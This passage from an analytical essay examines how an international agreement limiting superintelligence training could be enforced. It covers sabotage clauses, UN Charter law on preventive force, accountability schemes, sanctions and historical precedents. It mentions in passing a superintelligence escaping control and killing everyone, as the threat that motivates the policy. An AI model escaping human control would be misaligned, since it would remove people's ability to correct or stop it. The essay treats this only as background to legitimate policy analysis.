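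Suppose that China is close to Arland and refuses the inspection on day 7. The council then can't inspect, find a violation or recommend anything. Belland may still act on day 15, based on the engineer's records and its own judgement that sabotage is necessary. It could even have acted on day 1, because the duty to try sanctions first doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and nobody else has to confirm that the situation is urgent. Every member had accepted the limit that binds Arland, but Belland alone would have decided to enforce it.

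The review on day 40 has similar gaps. Suppose Belland's operation also cut the power to a store of medicines next door. Members must limit harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements", so Belland could argue that the damage was unavoidable. Arland could complain that Belland had misused Article XII. If the United States and China agreed with Arland, they could call for sanctions against Belland. If the two countries disagreed, the council could not act, and Belland would face no penalty from it.

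Arland's promise not to retaliate is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, since a government whose territory has just been attacked may well ignore it. The same promise from Arland's allies could matter more. An ally that wanted to stay out of the dispute could cite its treaty obligation, which would be easier to explain than refusing to help without one.

### Why the threat is written into the text

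Most arms control agreements leave it unsaid that a state may use force against a serious violation. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft could also leave this unsaid, but they include the threat because they see it as central to making the agreement work and expect a clear threat to deter better than a vague one. They especially want to deter governments that wrongly regard superintelligence as a prize worth breaking the agreement for. The danger of the technology wouldn't deter such a government, so it has to fear losing the project. They also acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its survival requires. If states will use force anyway, a treaty that mentions it can also specify when they may use it and what they must not do.

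Yudkowsky wants the condition for using force stated in plain words, since wars have begun because one side didn't foresee that its actions would lead the other to use force. He cites one view of the Second World War, in which Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read polite British warnings as conciliatory, and the belief that Saddam Hussein misunderstood American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He adds that without a plain statement, critics would suppose that supporters of a ban hadn't thought about enforcement.

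The Polish example also shows that stating a commitment plainly doesn't by itself make it credible. Britain announced its guarantee publicly in March 1939, five months before the invasion, and much of the doubt was about whether it would act. Article XII would define what counts as a breach and what might follow, but governments in Pyongyang or Moscow would still have to judge whether the United States and China meant it. If the council couldn't agree on an inspection, they would have reason to doubt it.

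Writing the threat down is also politically difficult. The US Senate and the Chinese leadership would each have to accept a text that allows the other country to attack data centres on their soil, based on evidence the attacker had judged for itself. MAIM requires no such agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure channels between officials, then share information about their largest systems, and only then negotiate limits. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resemble the early stages. Unlike the sequence that MAIM's supporters prefer, this one would have states build up the means of checking each other before they put the threat of sabotage into a treaty.

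### Who would be bound, and what prevents abuse

Members would have to stop forbidden work by any company or person on their territory. This would change little for most people, since few individuals own anything close to 16 H100s. Yudkowsky makes this point to answer critics who say a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, and he adds that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one.

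The agreement would also affect countries that refused to join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and the machines that make them, and could take Protective Actions against them on the same evidence as against each other. After the *TIME* article, critics objected that treaties bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that an alliance prepared to strike outsiders would be extraordinary, but thought it necessary because some states would never join. However, an outsider would not have promised to tolerate an attack, so it could retaliate without breaking any commitment under the agreement. The protection against escalation is therefore weakest when the target is a state that the agreement has the least power to inspect.

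A government acting under Article XII may not use an AI violation as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims, and it may not occupy land permanently. The public statement helps prevent such abuses, because a government that says it has targeted one data centre will find it harder to explain why it also bombed an airfield. If the council later finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, with sanctions or even a recommendation of Protective Actions against the offender.

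The requirement of a public statement fits badly with some of the methods the draft allows. States often choose covert sabotage so that they can deny responsibility, and Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, as a precedent. Under Article XII a state would have to admit what it had done as soon as security allowed. The target would then learn which limit it had crossed and what would end the interference. Hendrycks and his co-authors can only hope that a shared ladder of escalation would make this clear. But the admission would also put the target's leaders under public pressure to respond. A state that preferred to deny responsibility could delay the statement on security grounds, or sabotage the project outside the treaty without announcing it.

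The review is a more serious weakness, because it comes after the damage and needs the council's consensus. It has some force against a country like Belland, which both leading powers might be willing to punish, but much less against the United States or China, because the draft does not bar council members from judging their own conduct. If Washington sabotaged a Chinese data centre and cited Article XII, Beijing could demand a review, but the council could condemn the operation only if Washington agreed.

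## The case that only a collective decision can justify force

Under Article XII of the draft treaty, one member may attack a forbidden AI project on its own judgement. Many international lawyers would say that no treaty can give a state this permission. Almost every government has promised, in the UN Charter, to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a later agreement among some of them doesn't cancel that promise. People who take this view may be as worried about superintelligence as Yudkowsky is. Some of them accept that force could be right against a danger years away, but they think a state that wants to use it must first persuade others.

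### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, forbids members to threaten or use force against one another. The ban on threats matters for both AI proposals, because MAIM's ladder of threats includes strikes on data centres and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues includes a threat of force. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A threat to bomb data centres is therefore unlawful if the bombing would be, even if the government making the threat hopes never to carry it out.

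Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must report to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Allies may help the victim, but the article gives them no right to attack a country that has not attacked anyone.

Chapter VII gives the Council much wider powers. The Council must first decide under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures, which might include halting a training run while inspectors examine it. It can also order sanctions under Article 41 and ask members to cut communications with the offender. If it thinks such steps have failed, or would fail, it can authorise force under Article 42. These articles don't require the threat to be imminent, so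 the Council can lawfully authorise preventive force. Article 25 requires all UN members to carry out its decisions.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council is promoting a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so the United States and China could each use a veto to protect their own AI projects.

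### Pre-emptive and preventive force

Read strictly, the words "if an armed attack occurs" would make a state wait until it was attacked before using force in self-defence. Many governments and lawyers allow it to act slightly earlier, and they take their test from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 the *Caroline*, a steamer, was carrying supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the river, set the steamer on fire and let it drift towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

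*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook, divides the time before an attack more finely than most writers do. It calls force "anticipatory" when it responds to an attack at the point of launch, such as missiles about to leave the ground. "Pre-emptive" force responds to a tangible course of action that will soon become an attack, and "preventive" force responds to a more distant danger. The legal case for acting alone weakens as the attack becomes more distant, and governments choose their words accordingly. The 2002 US National Security Strategy called its policy pre-emption but promised action against threats "before they are fully formed", which is prevention.

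Most sabotage of AI projects would also be preventive, because the owner of a half-trained system would still have to finish it, find that it works and decide to use it against someone before any attack. Israel's 1981 raid on an unfinished Iraqi reactor was preventive in the same way, and the Security Council condemned it.

The main reply is that imminence is the wrong test for superintelligence. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had already criticised the test in the debate over terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. According to Banta's summary in *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), Buchanan thinks lawyers rely too much on how soon an attack will come and too little on evidence that someone is wrongfully imposing a terrible risk. If a state may forestall an attack coming in the next moment, he sees no reason in principle why it may never forestall a later one, though it should take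 special care because more can change in the meantime.

His argument suits superintelligence better than the weapons he had in mind. A new nuclear state has to decide to use its bomb, and others can deter it from doing so, as they have since 1945. If a superintelligent system escaped control, there might be no decision to deter, and the last chance to prevent the disaster could come months before any sign of an attack. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, thought the old rules were outdated even for ordinary weapons. He wrote in *The Rules on Preventive Force* that their "power, range and speed" had made a system of security based on borders too narrow. In fighting terrorism, the American and British governments have considered whether they will have a later chance to act, as well as how soon an attack may come.

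Nobody knows when the last chance is, so a government applying a last-chance test alone could claim that any large training run was its last chance to act. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) illustrates the trade-off with an example from the 1930s. Britain and France had better grounds for seeing Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then they would have to accept greater losses to stop it. The example favours early action only because everyone now knows what Germany did.

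A loss of control also fits awkwardly with self-defence, because self-defence is a response to an attack and a loss of control would be an accident. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave dangers that have no attacker. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of a Liberian tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, off the coast of Cornwall to burn the leaking oil, and no government protested. But most lawyers think necessity can't excuse an attack on another state's territory, and attacking a working data centre is very different from bombing an abandoned ship.

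### Sabotage that falls short of force

The Charter's ban covers force, and some sabotage is too mild to count. The usual reference on cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. It treats a cyber operation as force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. An operation that wrecked machinery, as Stuxnet did, would qualify. It is less clear whether an operation would count as force if it corrupted a training run or deleted a finished model but left every chip intact.

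Milder sabotage can still break the law. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that, according to the manual, an operation can violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territory or by interfering with functions that belong to government. Training a commercial chatbot is hardly a function of government, but the data centre where it happens may also hold tax or health records. Britain declared data centres to be critical national infrastructure in 2024, and van Benthem thinks such declarations may affect how the rule applies. Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can break a rule of sovereignty at all, with Britain the best-known doubter.

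Building a superintelligence breaks no international rule today, so a state that secretly spoils a rival's training run can't claim to be responding to an illegal act. If both states had accepted a treaty limit, exceeding it would be a legal wrong against the other members. The law of countermeasures lets an injured state respond to such a wrong with acts that would otherwise be illegal, provided it uses no force. The injured state must normally first call on the offender to stop, and its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The UN's International Law Commission, which wrote these conditions down in 2001, gave disarmament treaties as an example of agreements in which one member's breach injures all the others.

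In the invented case of Arland and Belland, Belland could therefore probably corrupt the run in Arland's warehouse lawfully if it had warned Arland first, but it could not lawfully blow up the warehouse. A treaty does most to make the least violent measures lawful, and those are the measures Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to use.

### Can a treaty permit force?

Several rules limit a treaty's power to authorise sabotage that amounts to force. One, codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't joined it. Members may lawfully refuse to sell chips to a non-member, but if they bombed its data centre, lawyers would judge the attack as though the treaty did not exist.

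The Security Council could extend an AI treaty's limits to states that haven't signed it, because the Council's decisions bind every UN member. It has imposed general rules before, as in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, whatever treaties those states had signed. For a resolution on AI, the United States and China would have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to use their vetoes.

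Among members, the obstacle is Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement. *The Preventive Use of Force* gives the strict reading, under which even the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide can't override the ban on preventive force. Scher and his co-authors call Protective Actions a form of self-defence, which would avoid the conflict if they are right. But members can't create an armed attack by defining one, and a count of arithmetic operations is far from what the drafters of Article 51 meant by the term.

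Presenting the coalition as a regional body would not help either. Article 53 of the UN Charter allows such bodies to take enforcement action only with the Security Council's authorisation, and a worldwide coalition is hardly regional. States have sometimes stretched this rule. When the United States put a naval quarantine around Cuba in 1962, it relied on a vote of the Organization of American States and argued that the Council had allowed the operation by not objecting. West African states sent troops into Liberia in 1990 without authorisation, and the Council praised them afterwards. Brookings' *Beyond Preemption* (2007), which came out of international discussions about the use of force, reports that participants had some sympathy for regional organisations that step in when the Council won't, but still regarded this as second best.

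### Consent in advance

The strongest legal argument for Article XII is that the agreement's members would have consented to it. A government may lawfully invite foreign troops into its country, but it is less clear whether it can consent today to an attack on its own data centre in ten years' time. Some lawyers think a treaty can record consent of this kind. Others hold that the consent must still exist at the time of the attack, or that the ban on force is one of the few rules that states can't waive by agreement.

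The nearest precedent is Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000. It gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. By joining, members consented to force that may well target their own governments. But the Assembly of heads of state decides whether to intervene, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. Article 4(h) gives no member the right to invade another on its own judgement, whereas Article XII would let any member attack another's AI project on that basis. Lawyers disagree about whether the Assembly also needs the Security Council's authorization.

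The African Union came close to using its power to intervene in a member state in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and warned that it might invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused them. Burundi's president said his people would fight the troops, and the AU's heads of state dropped the plan a month later. States will evidently sign a clause like this, but the case gives no reason to think they will enforce it against a government that resists.

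Cyprus is a closer and more worrying parallel to Article XII. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's constitution, and each reserved the right to take action alone if the three couldn't act together. Turkey cited this clause when it invaded in 1974, after the Greek military government backed a coup there. Lawyers still argue about whether "action" included force and, if it did, whether the UN Charter overrode the clause. Turkish troops remain on the island. The draft AI treaty forbids permanent occupation, which the Cyprus treaty did not do explicitly, but it too lets the state that acts judge whether action is justified.

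In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more careful form of advance consent, to protect new democracies from coups. An elected government would name the states that may intervene if someone overthrows it by force. They answer the objection that a state can't consent to force against itself by arguing that the people make the contract, with the government as their agent, and that the intervening states would use force only against whoever had seized power from the people. A legitimate government could withdraw its consent at any time. The Security Council could cancel a contract by a procedural vote of nine members, to which the veto doesn't apply.

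Neither safeguard applies easily to AI. A Protective Action would often target the same government that had signed the treaty, so the attackers could hardly claim to be defending its people's choice. Consent that a government could withdraw at any time would also be useless, because a government that planned to cheat would withdraw it first. The draft therefore requires a year's notice, but it also allows force against states that have completed the year and left, and those states no longer consent.

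### Which targets are lawful

A state that has the Security Council's approval to use force is still limited in what it may attack. Under the laws of war, attackers may aim only at things that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. They must call off an attack if the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Buchanan and Keohane note that these rules apply to all uses of force, whether or not the Council has approved them.

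After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) reviewed complaints about cluster munitions, the bombing of a train at the Grdelica Gorge and an attack on a refugee convoy near Djakovica. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign, but the committee examined how NATO had fought. It recommended against a criminal investigation.

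A company that trains AI models for customers may contribute nothing to its country's military action, even if other governments fear what it will build next. Its data centre would then be a civilian object, and a UN vote would not obviously make it a military one. Striking it is easier to justify if the armed forces use the same building, but the attacker then also has to take into account the harm to hospitals and payment systems that depend on it.

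### The High-Level Panel's answer to impatient states

A government that fears extinction might object that this law is badly out of date. The UN faced a milder version of the complaint in 2003, after the Security Council split over Iraq. Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a sixteen-member High-Level Panel to study threats to security. It included Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, and Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister.

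The panel reported in December 2004 and advised against rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51. It accepted that terrorists with weapons of mass destruction might justify force before a threat became imminent. But a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, which could authorise it. If the Council refused, the state would by definition still have time to try negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then ask again, because the threat wasn't imminent. The panel also thought that allowing one state to strike at distant dangers on its own judgement would allow every state to do so, which was too great a risk in a world where governments see dangers everywhere. By this reasoning, an American rule that permitted sabotage of Chinese AI laboratories would also permit Chinese sabotage of American ones.

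The panel knew that the Council had often been inconsistent and slow, and that states had used force illegally hundreds of times during the Cold War. It proposed improving the Council rather than finding a substitute, and suggested five tests for members to discuss before any vote.

| Test | What the Council should ask | The difficulty with an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the danger clear and grave enough to justify force? | The harm could be total, but experts disagree about how likely it is |
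| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to stop the threat? | A rival that damages the project also gains commercially |
| Last resort | Are there good grounds for thinking other measures would fail? | Sanctions may need months, and a training run may need weeks |
| Proportional means | Is the action the minimum necessary? | A cyber operation is milder than a strike, but its success is harder to confirm |
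| Balance of consequences | Is success reasonably likely, and would acting be no worse than waiting? | Against a nuclear power, the Council would have to weigh a war against a disaster nobody can measure |

Governments did not adopt the tests at the UN's 2005 World Summit. The tests now serve mainly to show what a careful decision would involve.

Superintelligence gives reason to doubt the panel's claim that there will be time. If a system could become uncontrollable soon after training, a state that lost a vote in the final week of training might never get another. But the claim is more plausible where states have agreed on a low ceiling on training compute. A project that has passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations is in breach well before it is likely to be dangerous, if the drafters have guessed right, so a state that detected it promptly could lose one vote and still have time to return with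 better evidence.

### Accountability before and after the act

The panel would not have penalised a government that misled the Council, or one that blocked a justified request. Buchanan and Keohane try to supply that in their 2004 essay. They argue that preventive war is justified only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attack and also avoid the dangers of doing nothing. Their scheme has these steps:

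1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states, in which it accepts the rules of the scheme.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. After the action, the reviewers check whether what each side said was accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. If the attack was unjustified, the states that carried it out face sanctions. If it was justified, the states that opposed it do.
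5. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state may take it to a coalition of democracies, which has its own procedures for holding states to account.

The penalties in step 4 could be substantial. According to Banta, governments that had wrongly stood aside might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace. Buchanan and Keohane expect strong states to try to avoid paying, so they suggest that an attacker deposit assets with a third party beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. To stop a permanent member from vetoing a review of its own conduct, the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that any nine votes would be enough.

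The draft AI treaty has no rule to stop the United States or China from blocking a review of its own operations. Adding one would take only a few lines, but both countries might then refuse to sign. Article 51 of the UN Charter is even weaker, because a state that claims self-defence reports on itself and faces no consequences if its report is poor.

Several critics doubt that institutional review can control preventive war. David Luban, a philosopher of law, feared that any general permission "would license too many wars", though he shared Buchanan and Keohane's preference for institutions that don't yet exist. Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, thought a government facing a distant threat can't judge how much force it needs and will be tempted to use the maximum. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (Lee 2005) objects that a good procedure doesn't show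 why the people under attack deserve it. Buchanan and Keohane's reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), restates their view that an appropriate institutional process could justify the decision, which leaves Lee's objection partly unanswered. A treaty answers it better for AI, because a member that breaks a limit it accepted has done something wrong, whatever it intended.

Banta argues that the scheme's supporters neglect what happens after a war, and tests the scheme on an imagined version of the 2003 invasion of Iraq that followed all its rules. He concludes that the procedures would not have reduced the harm of the occupation enough. This is a serious objection to overthrowing governments, but sabotaging a data centre requires no occupation. Supporters of bombing Iran's nuclear sites also argued that precision strikes would require no occupation, but most critics expected a much messier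 war.

The philosopher Henry Shue criticized other parts of the scheme but thought such accountability would do much to break the cycle in which each side fears a surprise attack by the other. A state has less reason to strike early if it knows its rival must first make a public case for using force.

AI would make the review after the act harder. When Iraq turned out to have no stocks of banned weapons, it was clear that the main argument for the invasion had been wrong. After saboteurs stop a training run, nobody can learn whether the system would have been dangerous. Reviewers could still use chips and training records to establish whether the project had exceeded an agreed limit, so the scheme would work much better under a treaty with numerical limits than between rivals who had agreed on nothing. It couldn't correct the worst mistake, because if governments blocked action and a superintelligence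 then killed everyone, nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

Buchanan and Keohane later lost confidence in the fallback in step 5. In their 2011 article, they warn that China and Russia would see a democratic coalition as a military alliance against them. One of them had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Chinese participants criticised the idea at length. They also worry that democratic leaders, who answer to their own voters, may discount harm to foreigners. The fallback would be especially bad for AI, because a coalition without China couldn't plausibly authorise force against a Chinese project or maintain a worldwide limit.

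### A duty to prevent

Lee Feinstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, then a dean at Princeton, argued in *A Duty to Prevent* (2004) that states have a collective duty to stop certain governments from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They modelled it on the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states must step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. States would exercise the duty through a global or regional organisation and begin early, with inducements, financial penalties and the seizure of shipments. Feinstein and Slaughter wanted partly to shift the burden of proof from the states raising suspicions to the states under suspicion.

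The duty would apply mainly to closed societies whose rulers face no checks at home, and also to states that sponsor terrorism and are seeking such weapons. Feinstein and Slaughter complained that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty treats "North Korea as if it were Norway". They meant the duty to cover Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not China, even under Mao, because a duty must be limited to cases where it can do good. Evans (2004), in *Uneasy Bedfellows*, welcomed their preference for collective action, but as co-chair of the commission behind the responsibility to protect, he was wary of linking that principle to their duty.

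Their test would focus on the wrong countries if it were applied to AI. An American company that lost control of its system would endanger the world as much as a dictatorship would, and American companies are ahead in AI. The draft treaty similarly shifts the burden of proof by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits is seeking superintelligence, but it applies this presumption to every country.

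After no stocks of banned weapons turned up in Iraq, Slaughter insisted in *The duty to prevent* that the duty does not entitle any state to act first and explain later. She compared the legal authority for a war to the warrant that police need before they search a house. The comparison sums up the case for collective decisions well, but it also shows a weakness of the Security Council, because permanent members can veto action against themselves, while a suspect cannot veto a warrant.

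### Kosovo, illegal but legitimate

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, and Russia and China were ready to veto any authorisation. Two days into the campaign, the Council rejected a Russian resolution demanding that it stop, by twelve votes to three. An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded the next year that the war had been illegal but legitimate. A committee of the British House of Commons called it illegal but moral. Littman, a British barrister, agreed in the critical commentary *Kosovo* that the war was illegal, and pointed out that ministers had told the public the opposite. On 25 March 1999 the defence secretary had said he was in no doubt that NATO was acting within international law.

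People who would sabotage an AI project without authorisation may want the same verdict. The intervention in Kosovo received it partly because the emergency was visible, with journalists interviewing refugees as they crossed the border, and because nineteen democracies had to agree before it began. Brookings adds that the good outcome helped to legitimise the war, and that the Council approved the settlement afterwards. But participants in the Brookings discussions would not accept success as a general justification for force, though some might have been more lenient about Iraq if inspectors had found weapons there.

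Successful sabotage of an AI project would cause little visible change beyond damaging a building and angering a government. The state responsible would have to justify the attack with intelligence that other governments had never seen and any project records it had managed to copy.

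## The case for upholding an agreement without sabotage

States could agree on a limit and leave sabotage out of the agreement, relying instead on inspectors, sanctions and controls built into chips. No member could then claim that the treaty allowed it to attack another's data centre. The main argument for this approach is that the threat of sabotage might weaken the agreement. Several writers support parts of the case, though most of them would not accept all of it.

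### How the threat could damage the agreement

A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide or fortify its AI work. In their criticism of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States might respond to Chinese threats by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and deliberately making its progress hard to assess. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Barnett and Scher also worry about secrecy, and suggest that governments consider an early ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and start tracking the location of every AI chip.

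A government that cheats would hide its work even if the treaty threatened only sanctions. The argument that threatening sabotage encourages hiding applies better to a government that follows the rules but fears a rival will wrongly think it is cheating. Such a government might spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that it was complying.

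None of these critics rejects treaties. Wildeford and Delaney tested MAIM as a prediction, and one path they sketch includes a treaty with China and better ways to verify it. Barnett and Scher later helped write the draft treaty that allows Protective Actions.

Sabotage can also harm people who rely on the same data centre for other services, as the strikes on Yandex did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging such a building would harm them too. Missile damage would take far longer to repair. The harm to these users is a good argument against striking shared data centres, but a weaker one against a covert operation that spoils one training run and leaves the rest of the building working.

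The threat of sabotage might also make governments reluctant to admit inspectors. Inspectors learn where a site gets its power, how its buildings are laid out and who guards them, all of which would help a saboteur. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would receive everything the inspectors learned, and any member could attack on its own judgement. The predicted reluctance is an inference from these terms, and the Cold War offers some evidence against it. From 1988 the Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile bases while American warheads were aimed at it, although the treaty that admitted them gave neither side a right to attack. Open societies can be reluctant too. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep treaties, recalls that when Moscow accepted almost unlimited inspections in 1987, Washington drew back from its own demand for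 them.

### Do treaties need penalties?

Abram Chayes, who taught law at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, assume that governments tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find it plausible. Their reasons are that governments negotiate treaties that suit them, officials follow established rules because reconsidering them every time would take too much work, and most leaders feel some obligation to keep their word.

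Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the figures, and punishing them would have achieved little. Chayes and Chayes recommend clarifying the rules, offering help and continuing to demand explanations, until a state that meant to cheat has no excuses left and must either comply or openly defy the treaty. They reserve coercion for "egregious cases".

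The best arms control example for this view is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. This one stood 700 kilometres from the border and pointed northeast over Siberia. Moscow claimed the radar tracked objects in space. The United States kept raising the matter and made further arms control depend on resolving it, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. In 1989, six years after American intelligence found the radar, the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to remove it.

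The parties to an AI treaty could not wait six years, because a training run may take only weeks. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work well enough even when most drivers go slightly too fast, but they accept that states demand stricter compliance when their security is at stake.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, doubt that good compliance shows penalties to be unnecessary, because states choose their treaties and may sign only the ones they can easily keep. They imagine a school board member who supports cutting the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. All the orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter, overlooking the possibility that her district's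 orchestras now play easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many arms agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II, the US-Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much deeper, and its members cheated. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties that cut nuclear missiles around the end of the Cold War were deep and had no penalties. They suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this.

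In one model, two countries each charge 100% tariffs. Both gain if both make cuts, but each can gain more for a while by cheating, until the other notices and raises its own tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper cuts require longer punishments. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

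Under the same assumptions, an AI limit would be hard to protect in this way. Downs and colleagues value each period at 95% of the one before it. A government that cheated and permanently lost the benefits of a treaty would therefore lose 19 times one period's benefits (0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 0.95<sup>3</sup> and so on). If a government valued a year of an AI treaty at 1, and the extra gain from secretly building a superintelligence at more than 19, no withdrawal of cooperation would deter it. The government might also become too powerful for anyone to punish. Members would need some way to stop the project before it was finished.

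Downs and colleagues admit that their argument fails where cheating brings no advantage. A government convinced that no one could control superintelligence would keep an AI treaty for much the same reason that drivers keep to their side of the road. Governments that see superintelligence as a prize are the ones that need deterring, but they also have the most reason to refuse to sign.

### Sanctions and the programmes that never began

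Downs and colleagues have in mind penalties such as tariffs and fines, so their argument doesn't by itself justify sabotage. Chayes and Chayes regard even economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks sanctions work better than their record suggests. His paper *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) draws on an analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and detailed case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

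He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. States that depend on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose, so they never start a programme and never appear in the record of sanctions, which contains only isolated governments that were prepared to endure them. In a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called the emphasis on sanctions in his later book "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

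The threat of losing trade with both the United States and China could lead most countries to comply with an AI treaty, since few could withstand that loss. Trade pressure is less likely to work on the United States and China themselves. They depend much less on other countries, and their companies already train the leading models, so a limit would have to halt work that began long ago.

Sanctions also work badly if a government expects them to continue whatever it does. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and substantial relief for a state that makes a bargain, and suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. The United States would find this difficult with AI chips because it already restricts China's access to them for military and commercial reasons. This leaves it less to threaten China with and gives China reason to doubt that compliance would bring relief.

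A treaty could at least stop an offender from vetoing its own punishment. Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Under the WTO, a ruling and any retaliation go ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues think states would not have accepted the WTO's more demanding trade rules without this change. An AI council could adopt the same rule for sanctions, although a powerful member can still get round it. Because the United States refused to approve new appeal judges, from 2019 a state that lost a case could avoid a final ruling by appealing.

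### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria is a difficult case for anyone who thinks an agreement can work without threats of force. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and President Barack Obama threatened to strike the Syrian government's forces. It was uncertain whether he would carry out the threat, because the British parliament voted against joining him and he then asked a skeptical Congress for approval. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons.

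The UN Security Council unanimously approved the plan on 27 September. Its *Resolution 2118* (2013) required Syria to cooperate fully with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to admit its staff. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told the Council that the text fully matched his agreement with the Americans. The United Nations' *Security Council requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) reported that the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. The Council would have had to vote again to impose them, and Russia could have vetoed the measures.

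By the summer of 2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria. The government would probably not have given them up without the American threat of missile strikes. But inspectors and ships removed far more than missiles could safely have destroyed, because bombing a chemical store may spread its contents.

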